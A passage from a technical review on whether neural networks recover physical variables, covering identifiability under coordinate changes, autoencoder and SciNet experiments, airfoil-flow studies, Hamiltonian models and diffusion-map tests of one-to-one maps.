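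Rotations pass this test. Let p = (x + y)/√2 and q = (y − x)/√2. Then dp/dt = q and dq/dt = −p, the same equations as for x and y, and the noise in p and q is again independent and equal. Under these conditions, (p, q) cannot be distinguished from (x, y) by passive observation, however much data is collected.

*Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the rotations by comparing two noise conditions, such as a bridge in light and heavy wind. The method requires that the system's own law stay the same in both conditions and that the noise act on each variable separately. The ratio of the noise variances in the two conditions must also differ for each variable. For the spring, suppose the second condition raises the noise variance in x to 4σ² and leaves it at σ² in y. The noise in p and q then has covariance −1.5σ², so it no longer acts on p and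 q separately. Under these requirements, the variables can change only in order, scale and zero point. The theorem does not require the equations to be short.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the noise acts separately on each physical variable. Any two full-rank noise covariances have some set of axes along which both are uncorrelated, so finding such axes doesn't show that the assumption holds. If gusts of wind disturbed two physical variables together, the method could return mixtures of them with no sign of the error.

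Hızlı and colleagues also rely on noise that changes with conditions or depends on its own past. With enough variation, they identify both the variables and the rule for how they change over time, except for the variables' order and a separate re-labelling of each variable's values.

An experimenter can instead intervene by setting some of the variables directly. Tolle and colleagues assume that this removes a variable's dependence on its past while the other variables evolve as usual. If, for every pair of variables, some intervention sets one but not the other, the variables are determined except for their order, scale and zero point. Three interventions can be enough for eight variables if no two variables are set in exactly the same interventions.

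They tested this on the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a two-variable model of a nerve cell that fires repeatedly. They simulated 200 runs of 50 seconds, with four measured signals and about one intervention every five seconds. The nonlinear model recovered the repeating cycle, while a linear one produced a spiral, so interventions could not make up for the linear model's inability to represent the true dynamics.

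Without time series, the requirements can be stricter. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) describes a result for general mixing functions that needs two separate interventions on every variable as well as undisturbed data. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) need a number of interventions that grows only logarithmically, even when it is unknown which variables each one affected. They recover a mixing matrix, so their result is for linear mixing, but it has finite-sample guarantees, which most of this theory lacks.

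Some methods assume sparsity, meaning that few things change or interact. Hızlı and colleagues cite a result that variables can be recovered if they change only rarely, and Hyvärinen and colleagues cite one for variables that each affect only a few measurements. Searching for the shortest equation is a looser version of this approach. It would reject u and v, whose equations have five terms, but not p and q, whose equations have two terms, as do those of the original variables.

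### What stays the same

A change of coordinates preserves the number of dimensions and the overall shape of the set of states. The pendulum's cylinder can become a flat ring, but not a disc or a sphere. States of rest remain states of rest, closed orbits remain closed, and each cycle takes the same time.

The stability of a resting point is also unchanged. Stability usually depends on the eigenvalues of Df, the Jacobian of the equations, which give the rates at which small disturbances grow, shrink or oscillate. At a resting point the new Jacobian is Dh · Df · Dh⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The spring's eigenvalues at the origin are ±i in both coordinate systems, so its oscillations neither grow nor fade.

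Away from resting points, the Jacobian's eigenvalues can change with the choice of variables. At u = 1 and v = 3, the Jacobian of the new equations has rows (−3, 1) and (2, 3), and its eigenvalues are about ±3.3. An analyst might take the positive one as a sign of instability, yet at the same state in the original coordinates the eigenvalues are still ±i. Changing variables can also alter distances, angles, the number of terms and whether the equations are linear. The spring's equations became nonlinear, whereas replacing x₂ with φ made the system of Brunton and colleagues linear.

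*Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025) uses such invariants to compare trained networks. Its method, DFORM, learns an invertible map between two models that aligns their directions of motion as closely as possible. DFORM ignores speed by default, so two models that it matches exactly have the same number and type of resting points and cycles, but one may run faster.

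### Comparing equations in learned units

An equation in learned variables can look wrong only because the variables are in different units. For example, if dx/dt = x − x³ and w = 2x, then dw/dt = w − w³/4. The cubic coefficient is different, and the resting points are at ±2 instead of ±1, but the growth rate at zero is 1 in both equations. In a term-by-term comparison, the cubic coefficient would be counted as an error, although the two equations describe the same motion.

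Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems*, allow for this. They disguised three driven systems as 64 measurements each and had an autoencoder learn variables together with a short equation. For a pendulum, the equation came out correctly without adjustment. For an oscillator with a self-limiting cycle and for a rotating rigid body, the terms matched the known equations only approximately, and only after an affine map s = Az + b from learned variables z to physical variables s. (The rigid body also needed its inputs converted back to their original units.)

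Allowing any change of coordinates would make the comparison too easy. Near any state that is not at rest, a suitable change of coordinates turns any smooth system into steady motion along a straight line, so unrelated equations could match over a small region. An affine map of three variables has only 12 adjustable numbers, while a general quadratic law for three variables has 30 coefficients, so two such laws are unlikely to match by chance under an affine map.

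A comparison should allow the re-labellings that the training method cannot rule out. A method that recovers each variable only up to its own nonlinear re-labelling could return y + y³ in place of y, and an affine comparison would wrongly reject that result. Zhu and colleagues do not prove that their training leaves only affine re-labellings possible. So although a match is good evidence that the equation is right, a mismatch could mean either that the equation is wrong or that the network learned something like u and v.

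## Do autoencoders find physical variables unprompted?

A network can reconstruct and predict well using almost any re-labelling of the physical variables, even if its learned variables are required to be independent. Training might still consistently arrive at angles or pressures because of how the data vary or how networks learn. Only experiments can show whether it does, and their results differ.

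### A double pendulum with 4.7 variables

Five of the nine systems in the video study by Chen and colleagues were real: a double pendulum, a swing stick (an ornament with two linked arms), an inflatable air dancer, a lava lamp and a fire. The other four, including the single pendulum, were simulations. The double pendulum is the most useful test because it is a real chaotic system whose four state variables are well known.

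The first stage of the method gave an intrinsic dimension of 4.7 from 100 videos of the double pendulum. Hod Lipson, who directed the laboratory, called this "close enough" in a press statement by Columbia Engineering (2022). The appendix by Chen and colleagues lists estimates of 4.71 for the double pendulum, 4.89 for the swing stick and 5.34 for a simulated double pendulum with a spring for its upper arm. Rounding these to the nearest even number gives the correct values of 4, 4 and 6, whereas rounding to the nearest whole number would give 5 for all three. Four other estimators gave values from 3.3 to 5.0 for the double pendulum.

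The even-number rule can fail outside mechanics. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, needed three variables for a fluid flowing past a cylinder. For the air dancer, the lava lamp and the fire, the original method returned 8, 8 and 24 variables, but nobody knows the correct numbers.

The second stage compressed the double pendulum's state into four learned variables. According to Columbia Engineering, two of them loosely corresponded to the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with angular and linear velocities, kinetic and potential energy, and various combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. When the team restarted the training, the variables were different each time, but their number stayed the same.

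The two unexplained variables need not represent anything new. When Chen and colleagues gave all four variables to a five-layer probe, it recovered each angle to within about 10 degrees, and the angular velocities with errors of about 88 and 127 degrees per second. The velocity errors rose to 164 and 380 degrees per second when they gave the probe four principal components of the wide layer instead. The four learned variables therefore contain a good deal of information about the velocities, although none of them matches a velocity.

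Mixing alone can hide a physical variable. If x and y are independent and have equal variance, the learned variable (x + y)/√2 has a correlation of only 0.71 with each, even though both can be recovered exactly by combining it with a second variable, (y − x)/√2. The double pendulum's learned variables probably also had a worse problem. Huang and colleagues found that variables trained this way often jump while the system moves smoothly, so they are not a smooth function of its state.

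### SciNet

Earlier work had produced much more recognisable variables. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) built SciNet, a network like an autoencoder except that its decoder receives a question, such as a time, along with the learned variables, and must return the answer, such as an object's position at that time. The learned variables need to contain only the information needed to answer the questions. All four tests used simulated data.

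In one test, the encoder received 50 positions of a weight on a damped spring, recorded over five seconds, and the decoder had to predict the weight's position at any time up to ten seconds. The network could use up to three learned variables. After training, one varied almost linearly with the damping and another almost linearly with the spring's stiffness, while the third stayed nearly constant. The prediction error was below 2% of the starting displacement.

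Stiffness and damping are parameters, not state variables. Every run began from the same displacement and phase, so the runs differed only in these two parameters. It is also hard to tell whether the network learned the stiffness or the frequency, because damping changes the frequency by at most 2.5% in these data.

Part of the success came from an extra term in the loss. SciNet encodes each learned variable as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and training adds the penalty

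(β/2) Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ²),

where β sets its strength. The penalty is smallest when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, which means that the variable carries no information. A variable that does not improve the answers therefore drifts towards this state, as the third one did. The penalty also favours variables that are independent of each other. Iten and colleagues helped it along by choosing the stiffness and damping independently, and they name correlated parameters as an unsolved problem. Since independence alone cannot single out the stiffness and the damping, the network or the data must have contributed something else, which the experiment does not identify.

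In the best-known test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them week by week. Its two learned variables were linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, so they replaced an Earth-centred description with a Sun-centred one, as Copernicus did.

However, the researchers had allowed the learned variables to change only by a fixed amount each week. In their simulation both planets move on circles at constant speed, so the Sun-centred angles advance by a fixed amount, about 6.9 degrees a week for Earth and 3.7 for Mars. The direction of Mars from Earth changes unevenly, and Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, so the restriction ruled out the Earth-centred description. It could not make the network store each planet's angle in its own variable, because any fixed linear combination of the two angles also advances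 steadily. The data also already gave one of the two Sun-centred angles, since the Sun's direction from Earth is Earth's angle from the Sun turned by 180 degrees.

In a third test, two particles collided and the single learned variable matched their total angular momentum. The fourth used qubits, the simplest quantum systems. The error fell until SciNet had two variables for one qubit and six for a pair, the correct numbers, but the variables were hard to interpret. A third variable for one qubit reduced the error slightly further because the qubit's states form a sphere, which takes three coordinates to describe continuously.

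*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) extends SciNet to learn the variables and their equations of motion together. The choice of questions, the independence penalty and the restricted time step all favoured particular variables, so the networks did not find them entirely unprompted.

### Plain autoencoders and wing sections

Tognaccini and colleagues removed most of these prompts. They trained ordinary autoencoders to reconstruct air flow around airfoils (wing cross-sections), with no questions and no independence penalty. Their only addition was a penalty on large encoder weights. They then tested the learned variables in three ways.

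R² measures how well a weighted sum of the learned variables predicts a physical variable. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than always guessing the average. The Procrustes error is the mismatch left after rotating or reflecting the learned variables to match a pair of physical ones as closely as possible. The affine error is the mismatch left after the best affine map, which can also stretch and shear the learned variables.

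| Database | R² in four training runs | Procrustes error | Affine error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin airfoils | angle of attack and camber: at least 0.9999 | 0.16–0.35 | 0.0001–0.003 |
| One Joukowski airfoil | angle of attack: 0.997–0.999; lift: above 0.998 | 0.10–0.16 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Airfoils with separated flow | angle of attack: 0.88–0.94; drag: 0.86–0.90; lift: 0.77–0.84; thickness: 0.13–0.29 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.30–0.37 |

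All three rows are for a bottleneck of two variables. The errors in the last row come from comparing the learned variables with angle of attack and drag, a pair that matched them better than angle of attack and lift did.

The thin-airfoil database contains 55 pressure curves, one for each combination of 11 angles of attack (the tilt of the airfoil against the oncoming air) and five cambers (the height of its curved centre line). Each curve has 257 points. In the linear theory that generated them, the pressure load at position x is

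α f(x) + m g(x),

where α is the angle of attack, m the camber, and f and g two fixed patterns. All 55 curves therefore lie on a flat plane in a space of 257 dimensions. An autoencoder could still have learned bent coordinates on that plane, like u and v for the spring, but every run that converged gave an almost perfect affine copy of α and m. The penalty on weights may have helped, since bending the coordinates and unbending them again takes extra work. Principal component analysis gives an equivalent result, because finding flat planes is exactly what it does.

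The second database uses the Joukowski airfoil, whose flow without viscosity has an exact formula. Tognaccini and colleagues kept the shape fixed and varied the angle of attack from 0 to 90 degrees, far beyond the range where the formula is realistic. They first recorded only the pressure and trained 100 networks of different designs, each with one learned variable. After rescaling, the median learned variable closely followed the lowest pressure anywhere in the flow. The angle itself, and many other functions of it, would have labelled the 91 flows equally well, so the agreement among the 100 networks is a real regularity.

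But it does not show that the networks encode the minimum pressure in particular. The first principal component follows the same curve, and it is a weighted sum of the pressures at all the grid points, not a minimum. The physics explains why such a simple method works here. Without viscosity, the velocity field at angle α is cos α times one fixed field plus sin α times another. Pressure depends on the square of the speed, so at every point it has the form

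A(x) + B(x) cos 2α + D(x) sin 2α.

The average and two patterns together reproduce the whole database exactly. Most of the variation comes from the strong suction near the airfoil's nose, and any variable that tracks this suction will resemble the minimum pressure.

Tognaccini and colleagues then added the velocities to the data and used two learned variables, which matched the angle of attack α and the lift with R² above 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lift of a single symmetric airfoil is proportional to sin α, so the flows have only one degree of freedom and trace a gently bent curve. The angle alone predicts lift with R² of about 0.96. Two variables equal to α and α² would match the angle and lift with an affine error of about 0.02, smaller than that of any of the four trained networks. The test therefore cannot distinguish a network that encodes lift from one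 that encodes some other slightly curved function of the angle.

### Separated flow and the missing thickness

The third database is much harder. It has 124 simulations of turbulent, viscous flow around four symmetric airfoils, with thicknesses of 4, 6, 8 and 10% of their length, at angles of attack up to 30 degrees. As the angle increases, lift rises, then drops when the flow separates from the surface (a stall), and later partly recovers. Plots of the learned variables show all these stages, with each airfoil's maximum lift at the correct angle.

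The affine errors of 0.30 to 0.37 look large beside the R² values, but they measure nearly the same thing. If the physical variables all have variance 1 and the fit uses all the data, then

average R² = 1 − (affine error)²,

so an error of 0.30 corresponds to an R² of 0.91. The angle of attack and the drag are therefore mostly readable with a weighted sum. Drag also rises with the angle, though, and Tognaccini and colleagues acknowledge that part of its R² may come from that.

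Thickness is one of the two parameters that generated the database, but its linear R² is only 0.13 to 0.29. The paper's conclusion is that the autoencoder organised its variables by the resulting flow rather than by the parameters of the simulations. The plots are consistent with this, but the learned variables can encode thickness even when the linear R² is low. For example, if the four airfoils formed four concentric rings around the origin in the plane of the learned variables, with thickness as the radius and points spread evenly around each ring, the best weighted sum of the two coordinates would have an R² of 0, yet √(z₁² + z₂²) would give the thickness perfectly.

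The real curves are bent, though they are not rings, and stall appears at a different place for each airfoil. The network could not reproduce those differences without some information about thickness. At small angles the four flows may be so similar that the learned variables barely separate them. A nonlinear probe could show where thickness is recoverable, but the published tests of thickness are all linear.

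Other studies use both linear and nonlinear probes. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) fits a weighted sum and a small neural network to the same learned variables, and treats the difference in R² as the amount of information that is present but not linearly readable. It repeats both fits on random numbers to check that the probes do not produce high scores by themselves. In one simulated environment in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), an extra training target made position harder to read with a linear probe but easier with a nonlinear one. A purely linear probe would have the same difficulty with the ring-shaped pendulum variables of Martini and colleagues, in which angular velocity varies outwards from the centre.

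### Why the results differ

The airfoil databases have one or two adjustable parameters, and the airfoil stays in the same place on the grid. As its angle changes, the pressure at each grid point rises or falls smoothly, so a sum of fixed patterns describes the pressure field well. Fixed patterns describe a pendulum moving across a video poorly, so an autoencoder needs a strongly nonlinear transformation to reduce the video to a few variables. This leaves more room for results to differ between training runs.

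Variance also matters because a reconstruction loss rewards capturing whatever changes the recorded numbers most. Near the nose of an airfoil, the angle of attack changes the pressure strongly, while thickness has a smaller effect. Similarly, a pendulum's velocity has little effect on a pair of video frames. Preparing the data differently could change the outcome, because multiplying one measured quantity by 10 makes its squared errors count 100 times as much. Tognaccini and colleagues list this dependence among their limitations.

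The studies also used different tests for a match. The Columbia team looked for a known quantity behind each learned variable, while the airfoil tests allowed a known quantity to match a weighted sum of all the learned variables. The thin-airfoil variables might also have been hard to identify if examined one at a time, since many of them mix angle and camber. The double pendulum's variables might have scored somewhat better in a joint linear test, but their jumps make a near-perfect score unlikely.

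Success with airfoils may not carry over to more complicated flows. Tognaccini and colleagues cite Jacobsen and Duraisamy's work on flow through porous materials, where a variational autoencoder trained without labels did not consistently separate the underlying parameters. *Representation Learning for Spatiotemporal Physical Systems* (Qu, Morel and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training on simulated fluids. A masked autoencoder learned to fill in hidden parts of a video, while a second network learned to predict its own internal description of the next frames instead of their pixels. The researchers then froze both encoders and trained flexible probes to estimate physical parameters, such as the ratio of buoyancy to viscous forces.

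| System | Masked autoencoder, mean squared error | Prediction of internal variables, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-propelled particles in a fluid | 0.160 | 0.079 |
| Two streams sliding past each other | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Fluid heated from below | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Pixel reconstruction did worse on all three, even with a nonlinear probe. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training task, because the two encoders also had different architectures. Neither network had a bottleneck of only a few variables.

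### Adding viscosity in a second stage

Some guidance during training can give a particular variable a clear role. Tognaccini and colleagues trained another autoencoder in two stages, using 272 flows around four thicker airfoils. In 68 of these flows, the air had no viscosity. The rest had one of three Reynolds numbers. The Reynolds number is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces, so a lower number means stronger viscous effects.

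The first stage used only the flows without viscosity and learned two variables, V₁ and V₂. The second stage used all the flows and added a third variable, V₃. An extra loss term held V₁ and V₂ at their earlier values, and V₃ stayed at zero for flows without viscosity. V₃ would therefore naturally represent the effects of viscosity.

At zero angle of attack, V₃ followed the Reynolds number closely:

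|V₃| ≈ 8.04 Re^(−0.2545), with R² = 0.997.

V₃ also grew with the angle of attack and with thickness, much as drag does. Setting V₃ to zero made the decoder produce a flow without viscosity, and restoring it added the viscous correction. For one airfoil at 10 degrees, the correction to the surface pressure agreed well with a separate calculation by a standard aerodynamics program.

The exponent, close to −1/4, depends on the choice of variable, even though it looks like a physical law. Replacing V₃ with its square would change the exponent to about −1/2 without affecting any reconstruction. The fit also covers only three finite Reynolds numbers. The steady fall in |V₃| as the Reynolds number rises is a sturdier finding, and it holds for all four airfoils. Tognaccini and colleagues call the method unsupervised because they did not supply the Reynolds number as a target. However, they did specify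 which flows had no viscosity when training the network, and that distinction gave V₃ its role.

Thickness was much easier to read in this model, with a linear R² of 0.83, so it is not inherently difficult for an autoencoder to represent linearly. The airfoils were thicker, the angles stopped at 16 degrees and there was a third variable, so it is unclear which change mattered.

### Learned coordinates in Hamiltonian systems

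A stronger form of guidance builds the structure of mechanics into the model. In Hamiltonian mechanics, a function H(q, p), usually the total energy, determines the motion of positions q and momenta p:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

In *Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) trained a network to learn H along with the coordinates, adding terms for friction and outside forces where needed. The network is a generator, not an autoencoder. It produces motions from random starting states, and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training continues until the generated motions are hard to tell apart from the data.

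The model has ten position coordinates, more than any of the test systems needs. A penalty proportional to Σ|∂H/∂qᵢ| reduces the energy's dependence on them, so coordinates that do not help produce realistic motion tend to become inactive. To count the active ones, Yang and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the positions in 4,096 generated motions and counted the components needed to explain 95% of the variance. They found one or two, as expected, in all 11 settings (seven simulated systems and four sets of recordings of real pendulums).

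They then changed one active component at a time and looked at the decoded positions. For the double pendulum, the two components corresponded to the angles of the two arms. For two bodies orbiting each other, the single component was the distance between them. This result is more direct than the Columbia team's partial match, but it concerns only the positions, because the model already pairs each position with a momentum.

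The result depends heavily on the penalty. Without it, the number of coordinates rose from two to nine for the double pendulum and from one to five for the single pendulum. A third of the usual weight still gave one coordinate too many in four of five systems. A researcher with an unfamiliar system would have some basis for choosing a weight, because higher weights gave stable counts and removing the penalty made the generated motions less accurate. The result also depends on the 95% threshold; at 99%, only one of seven systems tested gave the expected number in any of three training runs.

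One of the expected numbers is also open to question. Yang and colleagues expect one active coordinate for two orbiting bodies, because angular momentum is conserved and the orbital angle can therefore be calculated from how the distance changes over time. For three bodies that keep the shape of an equilateral triangle, they expect two, the triangle's size and its rotation. Yet the equations they derive for the two cases have the same form, and angular momentum is conserved in both. Both systems therefore have the same number of degrees of freedom, which is one if conservation of angular momentum removes the angle from the count and two if it does not.

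## How is a two-way map between learned and physical variables built and tested?

A learned variable can mix several physical ones, so comparing variables one at a time can miss a match between the two sets as a whole. Ioannis Kevrekidis, a chemical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, and his co-workers therefore compare whole sets. Kemeth and colleagues, who belong to this group, describe a procedure with three steps:

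1. Find out how many learned variables the data need.
2. Ask someone who knows the field for the same number of physical quantities that might explain them.
3. Test whether the two sets are one-to-one on the data, so that the physical values determine the learned values and the other way round.

The second step depends on human knowledge. The test can reject an expert's suggestion, but it can't supply a better one.

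### Computing the learned variables with diffusion maps

For the first step the group mostly uses diffusion maps, a manifold-learning method that Ronald Coifman and Stéphane Lafon introduced in 2006. It starts from data points x₁, …, x_N, each of which can be a picture, a list of measurements or the whole history of one object. Evangelou, Wichrowski and colleagues (2021), in *On the Parameter Combinations that Matter and on Those that do Not*, describe it as a random walk over the data:

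1. Compute the similarity of every pair of points, A_ij = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2ε). It is close to 1 for near neighbours and practically 0 for distant points, and ε sets what counts as near.
2. Divide each A_ij by the total of row i and the total of row j. This corrects for regions where the data happen to be dense.
3. Divide each row by its new total, so that it adds up to 1. The entry W_ij is now the probability that a walker at point i hops to point j.
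4. Find the eigenvectors of W. An eigenvector gives every data point a number, and averaging these numbers over a point's possible next hops returns the point's own number times a constant λ, the eigenvalue.
5. Sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, largest first, and discard those that repeat earlier ones.

Because the hops are short, the walker follows the curved surface on which the data lie and doesn't jump across gaps. A quantity whose eigenvalue is near 1 changes slowly along that surface, which makes it a good coordinate.

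Evenly spaced points on a line from x = 0 to x = 1 show why the last step is necessary. The first eigenvector is constant and carries no information. The next ones approach cos(πx), cos(2πx), cos(3πx) and so on. Since cos(πx) falls steadily from 1 to −1, it already determines the position. The next eigenvector is a harmonic, a repeat that adds no new information, because cos(2πx) = 2cos²(πx) − 1.

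On a strip 3.5 times as long as it is wide, three eigenvectors vary along the length before the first one varies across the width, so the two useful coordinates are the first and the fourth. Thiem, Kooshkbaghi and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Spaces for Coupled Oscillators*, explain a test that finds such coordinates automatically. It predicts each eigenvector from the earlier ones, using straight-line fits to nearby points. A leftover error near 0 means the eigenvector is a harmonic of earlier ones, and an error near 1 means it describes a new direction. With noisy data there may be no clear gap between the two groups of errors, and Evangelou and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold then becomes subjective.

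The eigenvectors only give values for points in the original data. For a new point, the Nyström extension takes the average of the known values, weighted by similarity, and divides it by λ:

φ(x_new) = (1/λ) Σᵢ W(x_new, xᵢ) φ(xᵢ).

### Fitting and checking both directions

The third step needs a function f that computes the candidate physical variables κ from the learned variables φ, and a function g that computes φ from κ. Researchers fit both functions on part of the data and test them on the rest, whereas a probe tests only f. If f fails on the held-out data, φ lacks something that κ contains, and if g fails, the reverse is true.

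Neural networks can serve as f and g. Evangelou and colleagues also use geometric harmonics, which express a function as a weighted sum of eigenvectors, much like a Fourier series. The coordinates kept after the first round of diffusion maps are too few for such a sum. Even the position x on the line is a sum of cos(πx), cos(3πx) and further terms, so fitting a function requires the harmonics that were no use for counting variables. The team therefore runs diffusion maps a second time, on the values of φ, and keeps the harmonics. The resulting formula also has exact derivatives.

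Those derivatives form the Jacobian of f. Kemeth and colleagues require its determinant to stay away from both zero and infinity on all the data, which is stricter than requiring it to be non-zero. If the determinant is near zero, f shrinks some differences between states almost to nothing, and g would have to magnify them again, along with any noise. A very large determinant causes the same problem in the other direction, because the inverse's Jacobian determinant is 1 divided by that of f.

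Diffusion maps tend to cause this problem at the edges of the data. On the line, the slope of cos(πx) is −π sin(πx), which is zero at both ends. At 1% of the line's length from an end, the slope is 3% of its value in the middle. This is why the positions Kemeth and colleagues recovered in their shuffled field were squeezed together near the ends.

The size of the determinant depends on the units, so it can be interpreted only after the variables have been put on comparable scales. Even then, the determinant can obscure the fact that f strongly shrinks one direction. If f stretches one direction by a factor of 100 and shrinks another to a hundredth, the determinant is 1, yet g would magnify noise in the shrunken direction a hundredfold. The singular values of the Jacobian would show this because they give the stretching factors separately.

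### A map that passes the Jacobian test and has no inverse

As the pendulum's energies showed, the Jacobian test only compares a state with its neighbours. Keeping the determinant away from zero and infinity does not change that. Suppose the learned variables (x, y) fill a ring with inner radius 1 and outer radius 2, and the candidates are

u = x² − y²,  v = 2xy.

The Jacobian has rows (2x, −2y) and (2y, 2x), so its determinant is 4(x² + y²). This ranges from 4 on the inner edge of the ring to 16 on the outer edge, well away from zero and infinity. But (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) both give u = 2.25 and v = 0. Every pair of opposite points shares the same u and v in this way, because the map doubles the angle, so going halfway round the ring in x and y produces a full turn in u and v.

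Fitting g exposes the problem, because a network trained to compute (x, y) from (u, v) has two opposite targets for each input. The output with the smallest squared error is their average, (0, 0). If the data cover the ring evenly, the mean squared error is 2.5, the same as for a network that outputs the centre for every input.

A round trip that starts from (u, v) can miss the problem. If g always chooses the point with positive x, going from (u, v) to (x, y) and back returns the correct u and v every time, but going from (x, y) to (u, v) and back sends half of the points to the opposite side of the ring. A careful test therefore includes round trips from both (u, v) and (x, y). Evangelou and colleagues also recommend checking the data directly for pairs of points with similar outputs and very different inputs.

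Whether the map is one-to-one also depends on which states the data include. If all the data had x of at least 0.5, they would contain no two opposite points, and the same u and v would pass every test. A map that is one-to-one on the data may no longer be one-to-one when the system reaches new states.

### Oscillators identified by their behaviour

Kemeth and colleagues applied the procedure to 512 simulated oscillators. Each has a state W_k, a complex number whose size is the amplitude of the oscillation and whose angle is its phase, and obeys

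dW_k/dt = (1 + iω_k) W_k − |W_k|² W_k + K(W̄ − W_k).

Here ω_k is the oscillator's intrinsic frequency, W̄ is the average of all the states, and K = 1.2 sets how strongly the average pulls on each oscillator. The intrinsic frequencies ran from −1.5 to 1.9 in equal steps. The pull was strong enough to bring all the oscillators to a common frequency, so counting their cycles would not have revealed their intrinsic frequencies.

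Each data point was the history of one oscillator, 240,000 readings long, with no label to show which oscillator it came from. Diffusion maps needed one coordinate to arrange the 512 histories. Plotted against intrinsic frequency, it turned out to be one-to-one. The equation explains how this is possible. When all the oscillators turn at a common frequency Ω, each must satisfy

ω_k − Ω = K |W̄| sin(δ_k)/|W_k|,

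where δ_k is how far it runs ahead of the average. Oscillators with a higher intrinsic frequency run further ahead, and these leads are visible in the histories.

When each side has one variable and there are no closed loops, a single plot fully tests the map, because a curve that only rises or only falls is one-to-one. The expert's part was also easy, because the researchers had put the frequencies into the simulation themselves.

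Kemeth and colleagues also used the learned coordinate for prediction. They treated it as a position along a line and trained a network to compute each oscillator's rate of change from its own state and how the states vary nearby on the line. When they widened the range of frequencies, the network correctly predicted that the collective oscillation dies out once the half-width of the range exceeds about 1.75.

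Diffusion maps can return more coordinates than there are physical quantities to ask for. In *Learning emergent partial differential equations in a learned emergent space*, Kemeth, Bertalan and colleagues (2022) repeated their shuffling experiment with a chaotic field on a closed loop, recorded at 256 points. Diffusion maps returned two coordinates, which traced a circle. The researchers used the angle around the circle as the position. It matched the true position apart from a shift, which arose because a loop has no natural starting point. An expert told only that there were two coordinates might have searched for a second physical quantity that did not exist.

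A data point can also be a snapshot of the whole system. Thiem and colleagues simulated 8,000 oscillators described by their phases θⱼ alone. Physicists summarise such a system by the order parameter R, the length of the average of the arrows e^(iθⱼ). R is 1 when all the phases agree and near 0 when they are spread evenly round the circle. One learned coordinate was one-to-one with R. In these simulations R settles at about 0.71, so the team started one run at R = 1 and another near 0 to cover values above and below that. Without the second run, they could not have tested whether the match also holds for weakly synchronised states.

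### Comparing models built in each set

With two or more variables, a visual comparison is much less reliable. In *Tipping Points of Evolving Epidemiological Networks*, Evangelou, Cui and colleagues (2023) simulated an epidemic among 10,000 people with 100,000 social links. Infected people infect their contacts or recover, and healthy people replace links to infected people with links to healthy ones. The researchers counted how often 13 small patterns of people and links occur in each network, then used diffusion maps to reduce these 13 counts to two coordinates.

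Their physical candidates were the fraction of people infected and the fraction of links that join two healthy people. They coloured a plot of the learned coordinates by each candidate in turn and judged the match to be approximately one-to-one. Smooth colours are good evidence that the learned coordinates determine the candidates, but weaker evidence that the candidates determine the learned coordinates, because a viewer could miss two distant points that share both colours. A ring coloured by u and then by v would look just as smooth.

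The team also trained a stochastic model of the epidemic in each set of variables. Both models had a stable resting state surrounded by a threshold, beyond which large waves of infection begin. Over 10,000 simulated runs of each model, the average time to cross the threshold was 0.317 in the learned variables and 0.334 in the physical ones. This suggests that the two sets contain much the same information about the dynamics. However, computing the same averages by solving an equation gave 0.377 and 0.274, so the agreement is looser than the simulations alone suggest.

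The average for the full network was 0.562. So although the two models agree with each other, both cross the threshold too early, possibly because they overestimate the random fluctuations.

### Six rate constants and three combinations

The most complete example of the procedure concerns parameters rather than state variables. ERK is a protein that carries signals inside cells, and the enzyme MEK activates it by attaching two phosphate groups. Evangelou and colleagues model this with six rate constants, three for each phosphate: k_f for MEK binding to ERK, k_r for unbinding without a reaction, and k_cat for attaching the phosphate. After attaching the first phosphate, MEK is still bound to ERK and can attach the second immediately.

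Yeung and co-workers had already shown by hand calculation that, when little protein is bound to the enzyme at any time, the outcome depends on only three combinations:

κ₁ = [E] k_f,1 k_cat,1/(k_r,1 + k_cat,1),

κ₂ = [E] k_f,2 k_cat,2/(k_r,2 + k_cat,2),

π = k_cat,2/(k_r,2 + k_cat,2),

where [E] is the concentration of the enzyme. All three have a clear meaning. The enzyme processes untouched protein at the rate κ₁ and protein with one phosphate at the rate κ₂, and π is the probability that it attaches the second phosphate before letting go. If S₀, S₁ and S₂ stand for the protein with no, one and two phosphates, then

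d[S₀]/dt = −κ₁[S₀],

d[S₁]/dt = κ₁(1 − π)[S₀] − κ₂[S₁],

d[S₂]/dt = κ₁π[S₀] + κ₂[S₁].

Evangelou and colleagues wanted to find these combinations from data alone. They ran the full model 10,000 times, changing each rate constant at random by up to 10%, and recorded the concentration of S₂ at ten moments in each run. They then used diffusion maps and discarded the harmonics, which left three coordinates: the first, third and ninth eigenvectors.

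A separate calculation supported the count. The researchers took one reference run and searched for rate constants that would reproduce it, starting from 1,000 random guesses. The solutions filled a three-dimensional region of the six-dimensional space of rate constants, so three combinations of the constants affect the output and three do not.

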